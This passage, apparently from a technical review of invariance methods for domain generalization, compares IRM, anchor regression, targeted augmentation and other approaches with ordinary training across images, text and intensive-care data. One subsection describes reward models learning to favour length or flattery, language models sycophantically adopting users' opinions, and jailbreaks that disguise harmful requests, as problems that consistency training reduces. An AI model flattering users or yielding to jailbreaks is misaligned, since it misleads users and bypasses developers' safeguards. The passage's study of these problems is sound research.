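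This hardly matters to someone who needs to classify sketches, because the model works on them, but it does matter for images that are rare on the web. That rarity may be why pretrained models fell so far behind ERM on the kitchen actions in Dong and colleagues' benchmark.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, show that the presence of similar images is only part of the explanation. CLIP turns images and captions into lists of numbers, and training makes the lists for a matching pair similar. For each test image, they measured two similarities before any training on the benchmark:

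- the similarity to the closest image in a set of 400 million web images;
- the similarity to a caption with the correct label, such as "a photo of a bird", which they call alignment.

They then trained the model on the other environments. The closest image predicted accuracy only weakly, while alignment predicted it very well. Accuracy was near zero for the least aligned images and close to perfect for the most aligned. Some images with low alignment may be mislabelled or hard for anyone to recognize, so some of these errors may not be failures to generalize.

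Teterwak and colleagues used alignment to divide five DomainBed datasets into images that pretraining had covered well and images it had not. On the well-covered images, recent methods sometimes beat a model trained on the test environment itself. On the rest, every method did poorly, and a recent CLIP-based method did slightly worse than a combination of older ones. Much of the apparent progress in domain generalization therefore consists of preserving what pretraining already provides.

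ImageNet pretraining causes a milder form of the problem. Yu compared training the whole network on the benchmark with training only the last layer, an approach that relies more on pretraining. On PACS, training only the last layer was slightly better when the test images were photographs (97.7% against 97.4%) but far worse when they were sketches (45.9% against 77.1%). The disadvantage grew steadily with the measured distance between the test environment and ImageNet. Yu interprets this as a sign that information about the test environments leaks through the pretrained weights.

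Yu therefore recommends pretraining without labels, which changes the ranking of algorithms. Fishr fell from third place to eighth with the 50-layer network. The new rankings also correlate better with those from networks trained from scratch, with rank correlations of about 0.6, compared with 0.26 for the old ranking.

Choosing settings by test accuracy also causes leakage. In Yu's experiments it raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.3 points, and by at most 0.7 when the same settings had to work for three test environments. These gains are small compared with the effect of pretraining but as large as many gaps between algorithms.

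### Spurious correlations in pretrained models

Pretraining on varied data reduces the problem without removing it. *SwordBench* (2026) found that CLIP models still do markedly worse on animals against uncommon backgrounds. Fazla and Hashemi give a possible reason. They show pairs of Waterbirds images that CLIP represents as very similar because the backgrounds match, although the birds look quite different. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

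Adding more web data may not solve this, because web data has its own correlations. Training on sixteen million renditions helps CLIP recognize a sketch of a cow, but if nearly all photographs of cows show grass, more of these photographs will not teach a model to ignore the grass.

Pretrained language models can also rely on spurious correlations. Sagawa and colleagues found that BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia, had an average accuracy of 82.5% on MultiNLI after ordinary training but 65.7% on its worst group. Kirichenko and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 92.1% on toxic comments and a worst-group accuracy of 55.6%. BERT dates from 2018 and is much smaller than the language models of 2026, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the problem is in current models. Yu cites studies in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4V lost accuracy under distribution shift,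 but those models are also several generations old, and a loss of accuracy can have causes other than a spurious correlation.

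## Where invariance has helped

In some experiments, invariance training beats ERM by a wide margin. The value of such a result depends on whether the comparison was fair to ERM, whether the researchers used the test environment to choose their settings, and how much the method had to learn from the data. IRM has to learn which features are unstable, while other methods rely on a designer who already knows that, for example, the colour of a stain should not affect a diagnosis.

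### Toxic comments

Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of IRM on real text in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*. They used comments from news sites that annotators had labeled for toxicity and for whether they were about particular groups of people. A classifier trained on such data may treat any mention of a group as a sign of toxicity.

The environments were modelled on Colored MNIST, with the mention of a group replacing colour. Mentioning the group coincided with toxicity in 80% of the comments in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The classifier was a logistic regression on fixed sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained language model computes from a text. The table gives accuracy in percent for four separate experiments.

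| Comments about | ERM, training environments | IRM, training environments | ERM, test | IRM, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 85.3 | 80.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Muslims | 84.7 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 57.0 |
| LGBTQ people | 84.4 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 60.5 |
| mental illness or disability | 83.0 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 62.5 |

IRM gained 5 to 10 points in three of the four cases. Adragna and colleagues estimate that a fully invariant model could reach about 80%, so IRM achieved less than a third of the possible improvement. They tuned both methods on the test environment, trying 50 random settings for each. That keeps the comparison fair, but both scores are probably higher than a user without test data could expect.

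To check that invariance was responsible, they gave the classifier direct information about whether each comment was about the group. ERM's test accuracy fell by 8 to 16 points, as expected if ERM relies on that information, while IRM's fell by only 2 to 6 points.

They then concluded that the stable feature IRM was using was probably the length of the comment. When they represented a comment by the sum of its word vectors, which grows with length, IRM scored 62.3% in the test environment. When they used the average, which does not grow with length, IRM scored 50% in every environment and ERM scored 12% in the test. Length does not make a comment toxic, and it would be a poor guide on a site that limits how much people can write. The inference is not certain, because averaging also makes all the text features much smaller numbers, and a classifier with a penalty on large weights may then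 have relied only on the group indicator.

### Planted and natural shortcuts in text

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* tests IRM on a wider range of shortcuts. The tasks are to tell helpful book reviews from unhelpful ones, to sort news articles by topic, and to tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. The study creates shortcuts in three ways:

- The label determines a planted word. For example, "moon" or "sun" appears before common words such as "the" throughout a review.
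- A hidden factor influences both the label and the planted word.
- The training set is a biased sample, such as one with mostly long romances and short thrillers.

In each case the shortcut is somewhat more reliable in one training environment than in the other, and it reverses in the test environment. For every combination of task and shortcut, IRM scored 7 to 58 points higher than ERM in the test environment and 2 to 12 points lower in the training environments.

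How far ERM falls behind depends on how reliable the training labels are. The next table gives test accuracy in percent for the first type of shortcut, after the researchers randomly flipped some training labels.

| Flipped labels | News: ERM | News: IRM | Reviews: ERM | Reviews: IRM | Plots: ERM | Plots: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.7 | 73.3 | 41.2 | 67.6 | 51.6 | 68.5 |
| 10% | 64.5 | 78.2 | 24.8 | 67.1 | 35.0 | 71.6 |
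| 20% | 41.0 | 80.2 | 11.2 | 67.2 | 14.9 | 73.3 |
| 25% | 30.9 | 80.5 | 6.1 | 67.2 | 7.5 | 73.8 |

On news articles with reliable labels, ERM beats IRM even though the shortcut, a planted word, reverses. The rest of the text already predicts the topic well, so ERM relies little on the planted word. As the labels get noisier, the text predicts them less well and the shortcut becomes more useful by comparison. This agrees with the original IRM paper's argument that ERM should do well when people can label the input consistently. The standard experiments use 20% label noise, which favours IRM.

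These numbers come from the search for the penalty weight, which the study chose by accuracy in the test environment. The same search casts doubt on the results for the hidden factor. With this shortcut, ERM beat IRM at every penalty weight in all 12 combinations of task and noise level, although the paper states that IRM consistently did better. IRM did beat ERM on this shortcut in the main experiments, and the paper does not explain the difference.

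The study also tests a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession. It uses Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies in which, for example, most nurses are women and most rappers are men. The classifier has to tell two professions apart. The researchers resampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's usual gender 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and never in the test set. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels. IRM averaged 78.8% accuracy over ten pairs of professions, compared with 43.4% for ERM, and did better on every pair. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies, where gender is more useful as a clue. However, IRM scored only 47.1% on attorneys and paralegals, slightly worse than guessing.

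The gains disappear when the shortcut is rare. In another experiment, the researchers inserted an actor's name into 5% of film reviews, usually Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. Test accuracy, averaged over reviews with helpful, misleading and no inserted names, was 73.9% for ERM and 74.5% for IRM with a light penalty, a difference within the noise. A penalty ten times as heavy raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered it on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. The heavier penalty also overcorrected, so that inserting Adam Sandler's name into a positive review made the classifier more likely to call it positive.

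Both text studies test IRM under favourable conditions. Each has one main shortcut, whose strength differs between environments by design and which the test reverses. Both also train only a linear classifier on frozen features, which makes it hard to escape the penalty by memorizing the training set. Neither shows that IRM is the best method for these tasks. To build the environments for comments and biographies, the researchers needed to know which group or gender each text was about, and they could have used that information to balance the data directly. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* leaves a comparison with group DRO to later work.

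### Anchor regression in intensive care

Hospitals provide ready-made environments. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) combined nine intensive care databases from three continents, covering 400,000 patients. They aimed to predict outcomes such as kidney injury and circulatory failure at hospitals absent from the training data.

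Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues devised, penalizes predictions that are too high on average in some environments and too low in others. The variable that defines the environments, here the database, is the "anchor". The method minimizes

Σₑ [ Σᵢ rᵢ² + (γ − 1) · nₑ · r̄ₑ² ],

where rᵢ is the residual for patient i, nₑ is the number of patients in environment e, and r̄ₑ is their average residual. With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. Per patient, each environment contributes

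variance of the residuals + γ · r̄ₑ².

Suppose one rule's residuals have a variance of 3 within each of two equally sized hospitals, but its predictions are on average 1 too high in one hospital and 1 too low in the other. A second rule's residuals have a variance of 5 and an average of zero in both. Anchor regression's objective is 3 + γ for the first rule and 5 for the second, so it selects the second when γ is above 2. The first rule's expected squared error would also be 3 + γ in a new hospital where its average residual is √γ. Choosing γ therefore means deciding how much larger future shifts might be than those in the training data. V-REx extrapolates similarly, but from differences in risk.

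Anchor regression's penalty is easier to optimize than IRMv1's because the objective for a linear model has no poor local minima, but it detects fewer differences between environments. In the two-variable example from the IRM paper, every variable averages zero in both environments, so the penalty is zero for any linear rule and anchor regression gives the same solution as ERM.

Londschien and colleagues tested linear models and a new version with boosted trees. They set aside three databases that were especially unlike the rest, including one from a children's hospital in China. For predicting creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, the penalty lowered the squared error of the boosted trees by about 3% at the children's hospital and by about 1% at four other databases. The linear models improved by 1% to 3% at three databases.

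These gains are small but useful. Londschien and colleagues calculated how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model of its own, and at several databases the penalty roughly doubled that number. The baseline is also strong, since it is the same model with γ = 1, and boosted trees are among the best methods for this kind of data.

Choosing γ is the weak point. The improvements appear when error in the test hospital is plotted against γ, so they show what a user could gain by choosing γ well. Choosing it by leaving out one training database at a time usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which Londschien and colleagues consider too small for the three most unusual databases, where the potential gains were largest.

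It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from invariance across hospitals. The penalty still helped at some databases when the anchor was the patient's diagnosis codes, which violate the theory's assumptions, or even the identity of the individual patient. Londschien and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust. It could also mean that the penalty partly acts as ordinary regularization, which discourages complicated models. In the linear models, the best γ was about ten times smaller when the ordinary regularization was ten times stronger, which fits that reading.

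The method received no information about which features were unstable, and the environments were real. But the models were linear or built from trees, and their 100 to 200 inputs were summaries of measurements that earlier medical research had found useful, so this is not the success with deep networks that IRM's inventors hoped for.

In *DISCERN*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also report a gain on such data, using a system that learns its own features. The system tries to remove the part of the evidence that reflects which patients a hospital enrols. If a hospital's patients with a disease are older than those without it, for instance, signs of age can look like signs of the disease. They predicted deaths across two American intensive care databases and measured AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. AUROC was 0.036 higher than with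 ERM in one direction and 0.035 higher in the other. Zhu and colleagues call these experiments exploratory, and two databases are too few to show that the gain is general.

### Randomizing a known nuisance

The largest gain on a natural shift comes from training the network to ignore a nuisance identified in advance. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) randomized a known nuisance in the training examples but preserved other differences between environments. The table compares their results with the best earlier ones, in percent.

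| Dataset | What the augmentation does | Best earlier result | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tumours) | varies the colour of the stains on the slide | 75.3 | 90.5 |
| iWildCam (animals) | pastes the animal onto a background from a camera that has also recorded that species | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| BirdCalls (bird species) | pastes the call into another recording from the same region and varies the microphone level | 31.8 | 37.8 |

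The restriction on backgrounds is meant to preserve information about habitat. Unlike the number of trees in a picture, savanna or rainforest helps identify the animal, since a wild elephant is very unlikely to appear in Guatemala. This is especially useful when the animal is blurred or half hidden. Pasting animals onto arbitrary backgrounds would remove this information, as would matching features across all cameras. Separating useful background features from nuisance ones takes knowledge of the subject.

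Gao and colleagues explain the benefit with a linear model in which the label depends partly on a stable property of each environment, such as its habitat. Suppose there are only three cameras, and the one in the savanna happens to show two trees while the others show more. A network can then infer the habitat from the number of trees. More pictures from the same three cameras would not remove this coincidence, but pictures from more cameras would. In the model, ordinary training generalizes poorly when there are fewer environments than features that vary between them. Randomizing the nuisance features reduces the number of such features, so fewer environments are enough. IRM faces a similar shortage, but it has to eliminate every unstable feature by comparing environments.

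On Camelyon17, the 15-point gain is about twice the usual variation between runs, which makes it hard to attribute to chance. However, choosing the augmentation is a kind of tuning. Pathologists already knew that hospitals stain slides differently, and researchers had studied this benchmark for years. An equally experienced designer might pick the wrong nuisance variable for a dataset whose test environment nobody has seen.

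### Paired examples

Another way to name a nuisance is to show the network pairs of inputs that differ in nothing else, such as the same digit in red and in green. Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, train on a small number of such pairs alongside the ordinary data. Each training step has two parts:

1. Adjust the network so that the two members of a pair contribute in the same way to its decision, while examples of different classes stay apart. Without the second requirement, the network could treat all inputs alike.
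2. Adjust it to predict the labels of ordinary training examples. If the network still gives different answers to the two members of too many pairs, make this adjustment smaller than the first.

Surner and colleagues' method scored 72.8% on Colored MNIST, compared with 66.9% for IRM and 73.1% for a network trained on greyscale images. They chose their settings using set-aside images from the test environment, an advantage shared by most earlier work on this dataset. With only 40 pairs, the method scored 67.6%.

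The method is most useful when the training data contain no exceptions to the spurious correlation. Surner and colleagues used a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appears on water and every landbird on land. Rebalancing is impossible because two of the four groups are empty. With 124 pairs, made by pasting birds onto the opposite background, the method reached 86.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 37.9% for ERM and 56.7% for the best competing method, which uses a language model to direct the network's attention. But the pairs also supply the kinds of images that the training set lacks, and the main comparison does not include ERM trained with those images added, so it doesn't show how much the two-part training step contributes.

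The results on CelebA are weaker. Surner and colleagues made each pair by using an image-editing model to change a celebrity's apparent gender. They tried to keep the hair colour the same, but hair and gender are hard to separate in a realistic portrait. They report a worst-group accuracy of 74.7% and compare it with 47.8% for ERM, a figure from an earlier paper. Idrissi and colleagues reached 79.7% with ERM on the same dataset by tuning it for worst-group accuracy, so the apparent gain of 27 points could come from a poorly tuned baseline.

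### Length, flattery and irrelevant prompts in language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem. They train a language model to produce answers that score highly with a reward model, a separate network that learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. If people often prefer the longer answer, or one that agrees with the user, the reward model may learn to give higher scores for length or flattery even when the answer is no better.

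Causal reward modeling, a method from 2025, adds an MMD penalty to reduce a reward model's dependence on specified spurious attributes, such as answer length. For length, it sorts answers into groups from short to long and penalizes differences between the groups' distributions of learned features. This is feature matching with the length groups as environments, so it has the usual weakness when class shares differ. If long answers really are good more often than short ones, even a perfect reward model incurs the penalty. Matching the distributions separately for good and bad answers avoids this.

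Consistency training uses pairs of prompts. One asks a question plainly, and the other adds something that should not matter, such as the user's mistaken opinion about the answer. The language model answers the plain prompt and is then trained to give the same answer to the altered one. Another version trains the model's internal activations to match, rather than its answers. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind found that both versions made Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to adopt the user's opinion. Matching answers worked better against jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request.

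Consistency training needs no labels or record of environments, only a way to generate the irrelevant additions. But it cannot correct an answer that was already wrong, and someone has to decide which additions are irrelevant. For example, a user's opinion about a sum should not affect the answer, but a recipe should change if the user mentions an allergy.

*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) applies the idea to reasoning. A large model rewrites each problem in four settings (mathematics, medicine, law and science) with the same logical structure, and a smaller model trains on all four versions. For each weight, the method multiplies the average gradient by exp(−τ · V), where V is the variance of the gradient across the four versions and τ is a constant, so weights whose gradients vary more across the versions change less.

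The reported gains over ERM are 12 to 14 points, but the evidence for them is weak. On one benchmark, ordinary training on the rewritten problems scores 65.1% in the main comparison, while training on the same problems without the gradient mask scores 75.1%, though the two should be nearly the same. Removing a component often lowers accuracy by exactly the same amount on three different benchmarks, such as 3.2 points on each. The smaller model, LLaMA-2-7B from 2023, also scores over 70% on competition mathematics, which is implausibly high for a model of its age and size. These results should not count as a success for invariance until someone reproduces them.

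### Does someone have to name the nuisance?

In most of these successes, a person either named the nuisance or built environments in which its strength varied. Results on Camelyon17 suggest that this matters. Varying the stain colour gave 90.5% accuracy, while in the WILDS comparison IRM scored 64.2% and CORAL 59.5%, both below ERM. The training setups differ, but probably not enough to explain a gap of more than 25 points.

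Whether IRM works can also depend on how the environments are defined. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* describes a study by Dranker and colleagues in which IRM brought little benefit on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, when the environments were the natural genres of the texts. IRM did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. Peyrard and colleagues similarly found clearer benefits for language models in controlled tests of bias removal than across varied collections of text.

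Invariance objectives have also helped with natural environments and no named nuisance. This was true of the intensive care results and of two earlier results on WILDS, where PAIR gained 3.2 points on satellite images and EQRM had lower losses on new cameras. So discovery can work on natural data, though most of these gains are modest. Constructed environments do not guarantee success either, since invariance methods nearly tied with ERM on Zhang, Sharma and colleagues' version of CelebA.

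IRM's better record in constructed settings could come from harsher tests rather than from environments that expose the shortcut more clearly. Researchers who construct training environments usually construct the test too, and reverse the link between the shortcut and the label in it, as they did for the comments, the biographies and Colored MNIST. At a new hospital, that link may barely weaken. The stain results are harder to explain this way, because the test slides came from a real hospital and nobody had chosen the colours to mislead the model.

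## Experiments that test the explanations against each other

All five explanations are compatible with a near-tie between IRM and ERM, so more near-ties on ordinary benchmarks cannot distinguish between them. They disagree about whether the training environments differ enough, whether the problem is in the features or in the classifier on top, and whether better optimization would change results on natural data. The table gives a rough prediction from each explanation. Different explanations could be right for different datasets.

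| Explanation | If training environments differ more | Main fault in a new environment | If training optimizes the objective better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objectives do not capture invariance | IRM's lead over ERM grows | features | little change, because the optimum itself is wrong |
| Large networks escape the penalty | little change while the network memorizes | features | IRM gains, if the change also prevents memorization |
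| The benchmarks do not test for spurious correlations | little change unless the test reverses a correlation | neither, since spurious features still help | little change on current benchmarks |
| Invariant features are the wrong target | IRM drops more useful features | IRM's features, which lack information | lower average accuracy |
| Varied data and rebalancing work better | ERM gains too | classifier | little change |

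### Whether the training environments differ enough

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, varied the gap between how often colour disagreed with the label in the two training environments of Colored MNIST. The overall rate of disagreement was always 20%, so colour was equally useful to ERM at every gap. With a gap of 20 points, for example, the rates were 10% and 30%. With no gap, nothing in the data shows that colour is the unstable feature.

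IRMv1 beat ERM in the reversed test environment as soon as there was any gap, and beat chance once the gap reached 5 points. Its accuracy kept rising with the gap and came close to the 70.6% of a network trained without colour. This is what the first explanation predicts.

The number of environments mattered much less. Choe and colleagues also split the images into 2, 3, 5 or 10 environments, with colour disagreeing between 10% and 30% of the time. IRMv1 scored 70.1% with two environments and 68.4% with ten. Colored MNIST has only one spurious feature, so two environments are enough according to the theory.

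Two further experiments show when a gap is not enough. In one, the share of flipped labels also differed between environments, so shape was no longer a perfectly stable predictor. IRMv1 still scored 70.4% when that share differed by 5 points, but only about 50% when it differed by 10, the same as the gap for colour. With larger differences, it increasingly relied on colour. IRMv1 therefore relies on whichever feature's relationship with the label varies less, which is a problem if causal relationships vary as much between places as Machlanski and colleagues found. In the other experiment, no labels were flipped and the gap for colour was 10 points. ERM scored 92.7%, IRMv1 91.0% and a network without colour 97.9%, so colour still lowered accuracy and IRMv1 did not prevent this.

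Environments can also differ without exposing a spurious feature. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), each label had two colours, mixed 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM, while a greyscale network worked perfectly. If the two labels shared no colours, IRM failed because a rule based on colour was invariant. Each colour then went with the same label in both environments, and only its frequency changed.

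*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* varies diversity and sample size together. For a linear model with normally distributed data, it proves that the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (m · γ²),

where d is the number of input dimensions, k the number of invariant ones, m the number of environments, and γ a measure of how differently the environments shift the spurious features. Halving γ quadruples the number of examples. If the environments do not differ at all, no number is enough.

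The next table gives worst-group accuracy on Colored MNIST, in percent. The first column is the difference between environments in how often colour disagrees with the label.

| Difference | Training images | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 54 | 61 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 69 | 76 |
| 0.8 | 2,000 | 76 | 84 |

Both methods did better with 1,000 images from differing environments than with 2,000 from identical ones. The paper concludes that more samples alone cannot make up for missing diversity. Its theorem supports this, but the experiment does so only indirectly, because it tests just one sample size with identical environments.

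IRM gained 23 points as diversity rose, and ERM gained 22. But IRM already led by 7 points when the environments were identical and comparing them could provide no information. Most of its final 8-point lead may therefore come from something other than differences between environments, such as the penalty acting as ordinary regularization.

ERM's large gain also has a simple explanation. If the rate of disagreement differs by 0.8 between two environments, colour must be wrong at least 80% of the time in one of them. In an equal mix of the two, colour then agrees with the label only 40% to 60% of the time, so it does little to help ERM predict the label. This favours the view that most of the improvement comes from varied data. Choe and colleagues kept the average rate of disagreement fixed, which makes their experiment the better test of what the invariance penalty adds.

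IRM's lead over ERM in worst-group accuracy shrank from 6 points to 1 on CelebA and from 6 points to 2 on Waterbirds as "diversity" rose. However, "diversity" in these experiments meant a weaker spurious correlation in all the training data, which helps ERM directly.

*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) more clearly separates the effect of extra diversity from that of extra data, using a small linear simulation. Its invariance method kept improving as the number of environments grew from one to five, while ordinary regression on the pooled data gained little from the additional examples.

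### Whether the fault lies in the features or the classifier

Last-layer retraining suggested that ERM often learns good features and then weights them badly. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, measured how much each part contributes. They calculate four error rates for a trained network:

1. its error in the training environments;
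2. the lowest error in the test environments that any new last layer could achieve on the same features;
3. the error in the test environments of a last layer fitted to the training and test environments together;
4. its actual error in the test environments.

Suppose these are 2%, 5%, 9% and 30%. The network underfits the training data by 2 points. Features that do not separate the classes well in the new environments add 3 points. Another 4 points come from the classes occupying different regions of the feature space in the old and new environments, so that no single classifier suits both. The remaining 21 points come from the classifier, since a better one exists for these features.

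In a version of Colored MNIST, each environment gave three digits their own colours, and a new environment used new colours. The features separated the digits almost perfectly in every environment, and nearly all of the error came from the last two parts. The methods made the features look alike across the training environments but not in the new one, where the error was usually above 80%, worse than guessing. One exception was a method that penalizes statistical dependence between features and environments. Its error fell to 9% at one penalty weight, but the features collapsed at larger weights.

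Among the networks that performed well on the Camelyon17 tumour data, the largest source of error at the validation hospital was features that separated the classes poorly. Making the features more alike across hospitals did not reduce the error. Even with ERM, the features became more alike as training went on, and they then became less useful at the test hospital.

Galstyan and colleagues next took a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels and trained only the last layer on the tumour data. The table gives error rates in percent.

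| Features | Training of the last layer | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| learned from scratch | ERM | 16.4 | 28.7 |
| pretrained, frozen | ERM | 13.8 | 7.7 |
| pretrained, frozen | ERM, no penalty on large weights | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| pretrained, frozen | group DRO | 14.0 | 7.8 |
| pretrained, frozen | IRM | 14.7 | 8.1 |

Changing the features cut the error at the test hospital by about 21 points, while changing the objective made a difference of about one point. IRM therefore added nothing once the features were good, but the comparison does not show that freezing caused the improvement, because the frozen network also had a different architecture and had been pretrained on ImageNet. Whether the features or the classifier is the problem thus depends on the dataset, and results on Colored MNIST are a poor guide to results on the tumour data.

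### Whether better optimization would help

A method can fail because its objective has the wrong optimum or because training does not reach the correct optimum. These causes are hard to tell apart on photographs because nobody knows the correct predictor. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced six small problems with known answers. Three of IRM's inventors co-wrote the paper.

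Each problem has five stable features, five spurious ones and three environments with 10,000 examples each. In the test data, the spurious features are shuffled between examples, so only a model that ignores them does well. A linear model with ten inputs cannot memorize 30,000 examples, which rules out overfitting as the explanation.

The table gives average test error for three of the problems and one variant. The first row is squared error and the others are percentages. AND-mask changes a weight only if the gradients from most environments would move it in the same direction. The oracle is ERM trained on data where the spurious features are shuffled.

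| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | IGA | AND-mask | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| regression from causes and effects | 13.4 | 11.2 | 17.5 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| cows and camels | 42 | 45 | 45 | 44 | 0 |
| small stable margin | 48 | 49 | 47 | 34 | 0 |
| small stable margin, inputs mixed together | 48 | 49 | 48 | 47 | 0 |

IRMv1 came close to the oracle's performance only on the regression problem, which resembles the example from its original paper. It failed on the two classification problems for different reasons.

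In the "small stable margin" problem, the stable features separate the classes by the same small distance in every environment, while the spurious features separate them by a larger distance that varies between environments. Aubin and colleagues found that IRMv1 approached the oracle with about six environments, one more than the number of spurious features. The main obstacle was therefore having too few environments, which better optimization could not have fixed.

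In the cow and camel problem, IRMv1 did not overtake ERM even with more environments. The animal features determine the label perfectly but are a hundred times smaller than the background features, so a classifier needs very large weights to use them. Gradient descent reaches such weights slowly, and regularization penalizes them. This failure comes mostly from optimization, and it affects ERM as well.

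Tuning may have contributed too. Aubin and colleagues chose settings using data from the training environments, where the spurious features were still useful. De Bartolomeis et al. later showed in *Enhancing Unit-Tests for Invariance Discovery* that established methods can solve one of the six problems with better tuning alone.

Some failures may be impossible for any practical optimizer to fix. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* constructs problems in which the data identify the invariant feature and an exhaustive search can find it. No fast algorithm can find it if a related search problem is as hard as the authors assume. In the paper's simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. The proof covers only specially constructed problems, so it does not show that learning from photographs is this hard.

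PAIR is still the most direct evidence on natural data. It recovered much of the accuracy that IRMv1 had lost on WILDS but seldom clearly outperformed ERM.

### Adding label noise to natural data

*Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) tested an advantage that invariance methods should have over ERM when some training labels are wrong. A large network that fits every training example has to memorize the wrong labels, which makes it more likely to rely on shortcuts.

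Suppose the background matches the true label in 99% of 1,000 photographs. With correct labels, a network that uses the background must memorize 10 exceptions, and one that uses the animal's shape none. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the first must memorize about 255 photographs and the second 250. The advantage of shape has halved, from 10 photographs to 5. In general it is

n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η),

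where n is the number of examples, γ here is the share in which the spurious feature matches the true label, and η is the share of flipped labels. Qiao and Low prove for a linear model that the shortcut solution has smaller weights, which gradient descent prefers, if the stable feature's extra complexity outweighs this advantage.

Invariance penalties hinder such memorization. The IRMv1 penalty almost vanishes at large margins but peaks at smaller ones, and with a large penalty weight, training pushes the output back down before it passes that peak. On Colored MNIST with 25% flipped labels, IRM and V-REx had not memorized much after 20,000 steps, while ERM and group DRO had. This counts against the idea that large networks always escape the penalty, at least on this dataset.

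The advantage did not carry over to natural images. The table shows percentage accuracy for the worst group on Waterbirds and CelebA and for new locations on Terra Incognita.

| Dataset | Flipped labels | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, two environments | 0% | 81.5 | 78.5 | 78.3 |
| Waterbirds, two environments | 10% | 64.6 | 63.3 | 66.6 |
| CelebA, two environments | 0% | 71.7 | 75.4 | 73.9 |
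| CelebA, two environments | 10% | 65.4 | 62.4 | 69.9 |
| Terra Incognita | 10% | 52.1 | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 25% | 48.5 | 44.4 | 48.9 |

V-REx did best on both noisy two-environment datasets, but IRM did worse than ERM on both. Poor model selection cannot explain the lack of a consistent gain, because Qiao and Low used data from the test distribution to select the networks.

They suggest three reasons. First, pretrained networks need fewer training steps, which leaves less time for memorization. Second, the spurious feature may not be easier to learn than the stable one, as with gender and hair colour in CelebA. Third, the spurious correlation differed in strength by less than two percentage points between the two environments. IRMv1 needed a gap of 5 points to beat chance in Choe and colleagues' experiment, so the Waterbirds and CelebA results are weak evidence of how it would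 perform with more diverse environments.

Label noise can also change what a benchmark measures. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on Colored MNIST rise together when few labels are wrong, but move in opposite directions when many are. They rise together again if training stops before the network fits the noisy labels. The paper finds the same kind of reversal on a dataset of satellite images.

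### The missing experiment

None of these experiments combines natural data, a measured reversal of a spurious correlation, many environments, and tuning without test data. The WILDS camera dataset has 243 training cameras, but the WILDS paper did not measure whether any particular correlation reverses at the new cameras. Galstyan and colleagues used natural data, but from only three training hospitals. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, the researchers set the strength of each shortcut themselves.

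A suitable experiment could use scans from a hundred or more hospitals. Annotators would record a suspected shortcut, such as a chest tube, without giving these labels to the invariance methods. Researchers could then measure how strongly the shortcut predicts the diagnosis at each hospital, and test the methods on hospitals where the link reverses.

The experiments would need to separately vary the number of hospitals, how much they differ and the number of scans. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) argues that more data from the same distribution may only reinforce a bias. In a simulation by Qiao and Low, however, more data of the same kind reduced ERM's errors on the rare groups, even with noisy labels. If IRM improved with more varied hospitals but not with more scans, too little diversity would be the likely cause of its earlier failures. If ERM improved just as much, IRM's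 penalty would be unnecessary.

The researchers should also check that there is something invariant to find. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, point out that if hospitals use different diagnostic criteria, in general no representation of an X-ray has the same relationship to the diagnosis everywhere. Their alternative gives each hospital its own offset,

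chance of a positive diagnosis = g(score of the X-ray + offset of the hospital),

where g turns a number into a probability. It learns how much the offsets vary and averages over them at a new hospital. They report that this beats invariance methods in a range of difficult settings. Including it would help to show whether invariance is the wrong target.

Choosing the settings is the hardest part of the experiment to design. If the shortcut still works at every validation hospital, selection will favour networks that use it, regardless of their training objective. If the shortcut reverses at some of those hospitals, selection can favour invariant networks, but it will also help ERM, which might then match the invariance objectives. The experiment would therefore have to be run with both kinds of validation set, with the test hospitals set aside until the end.
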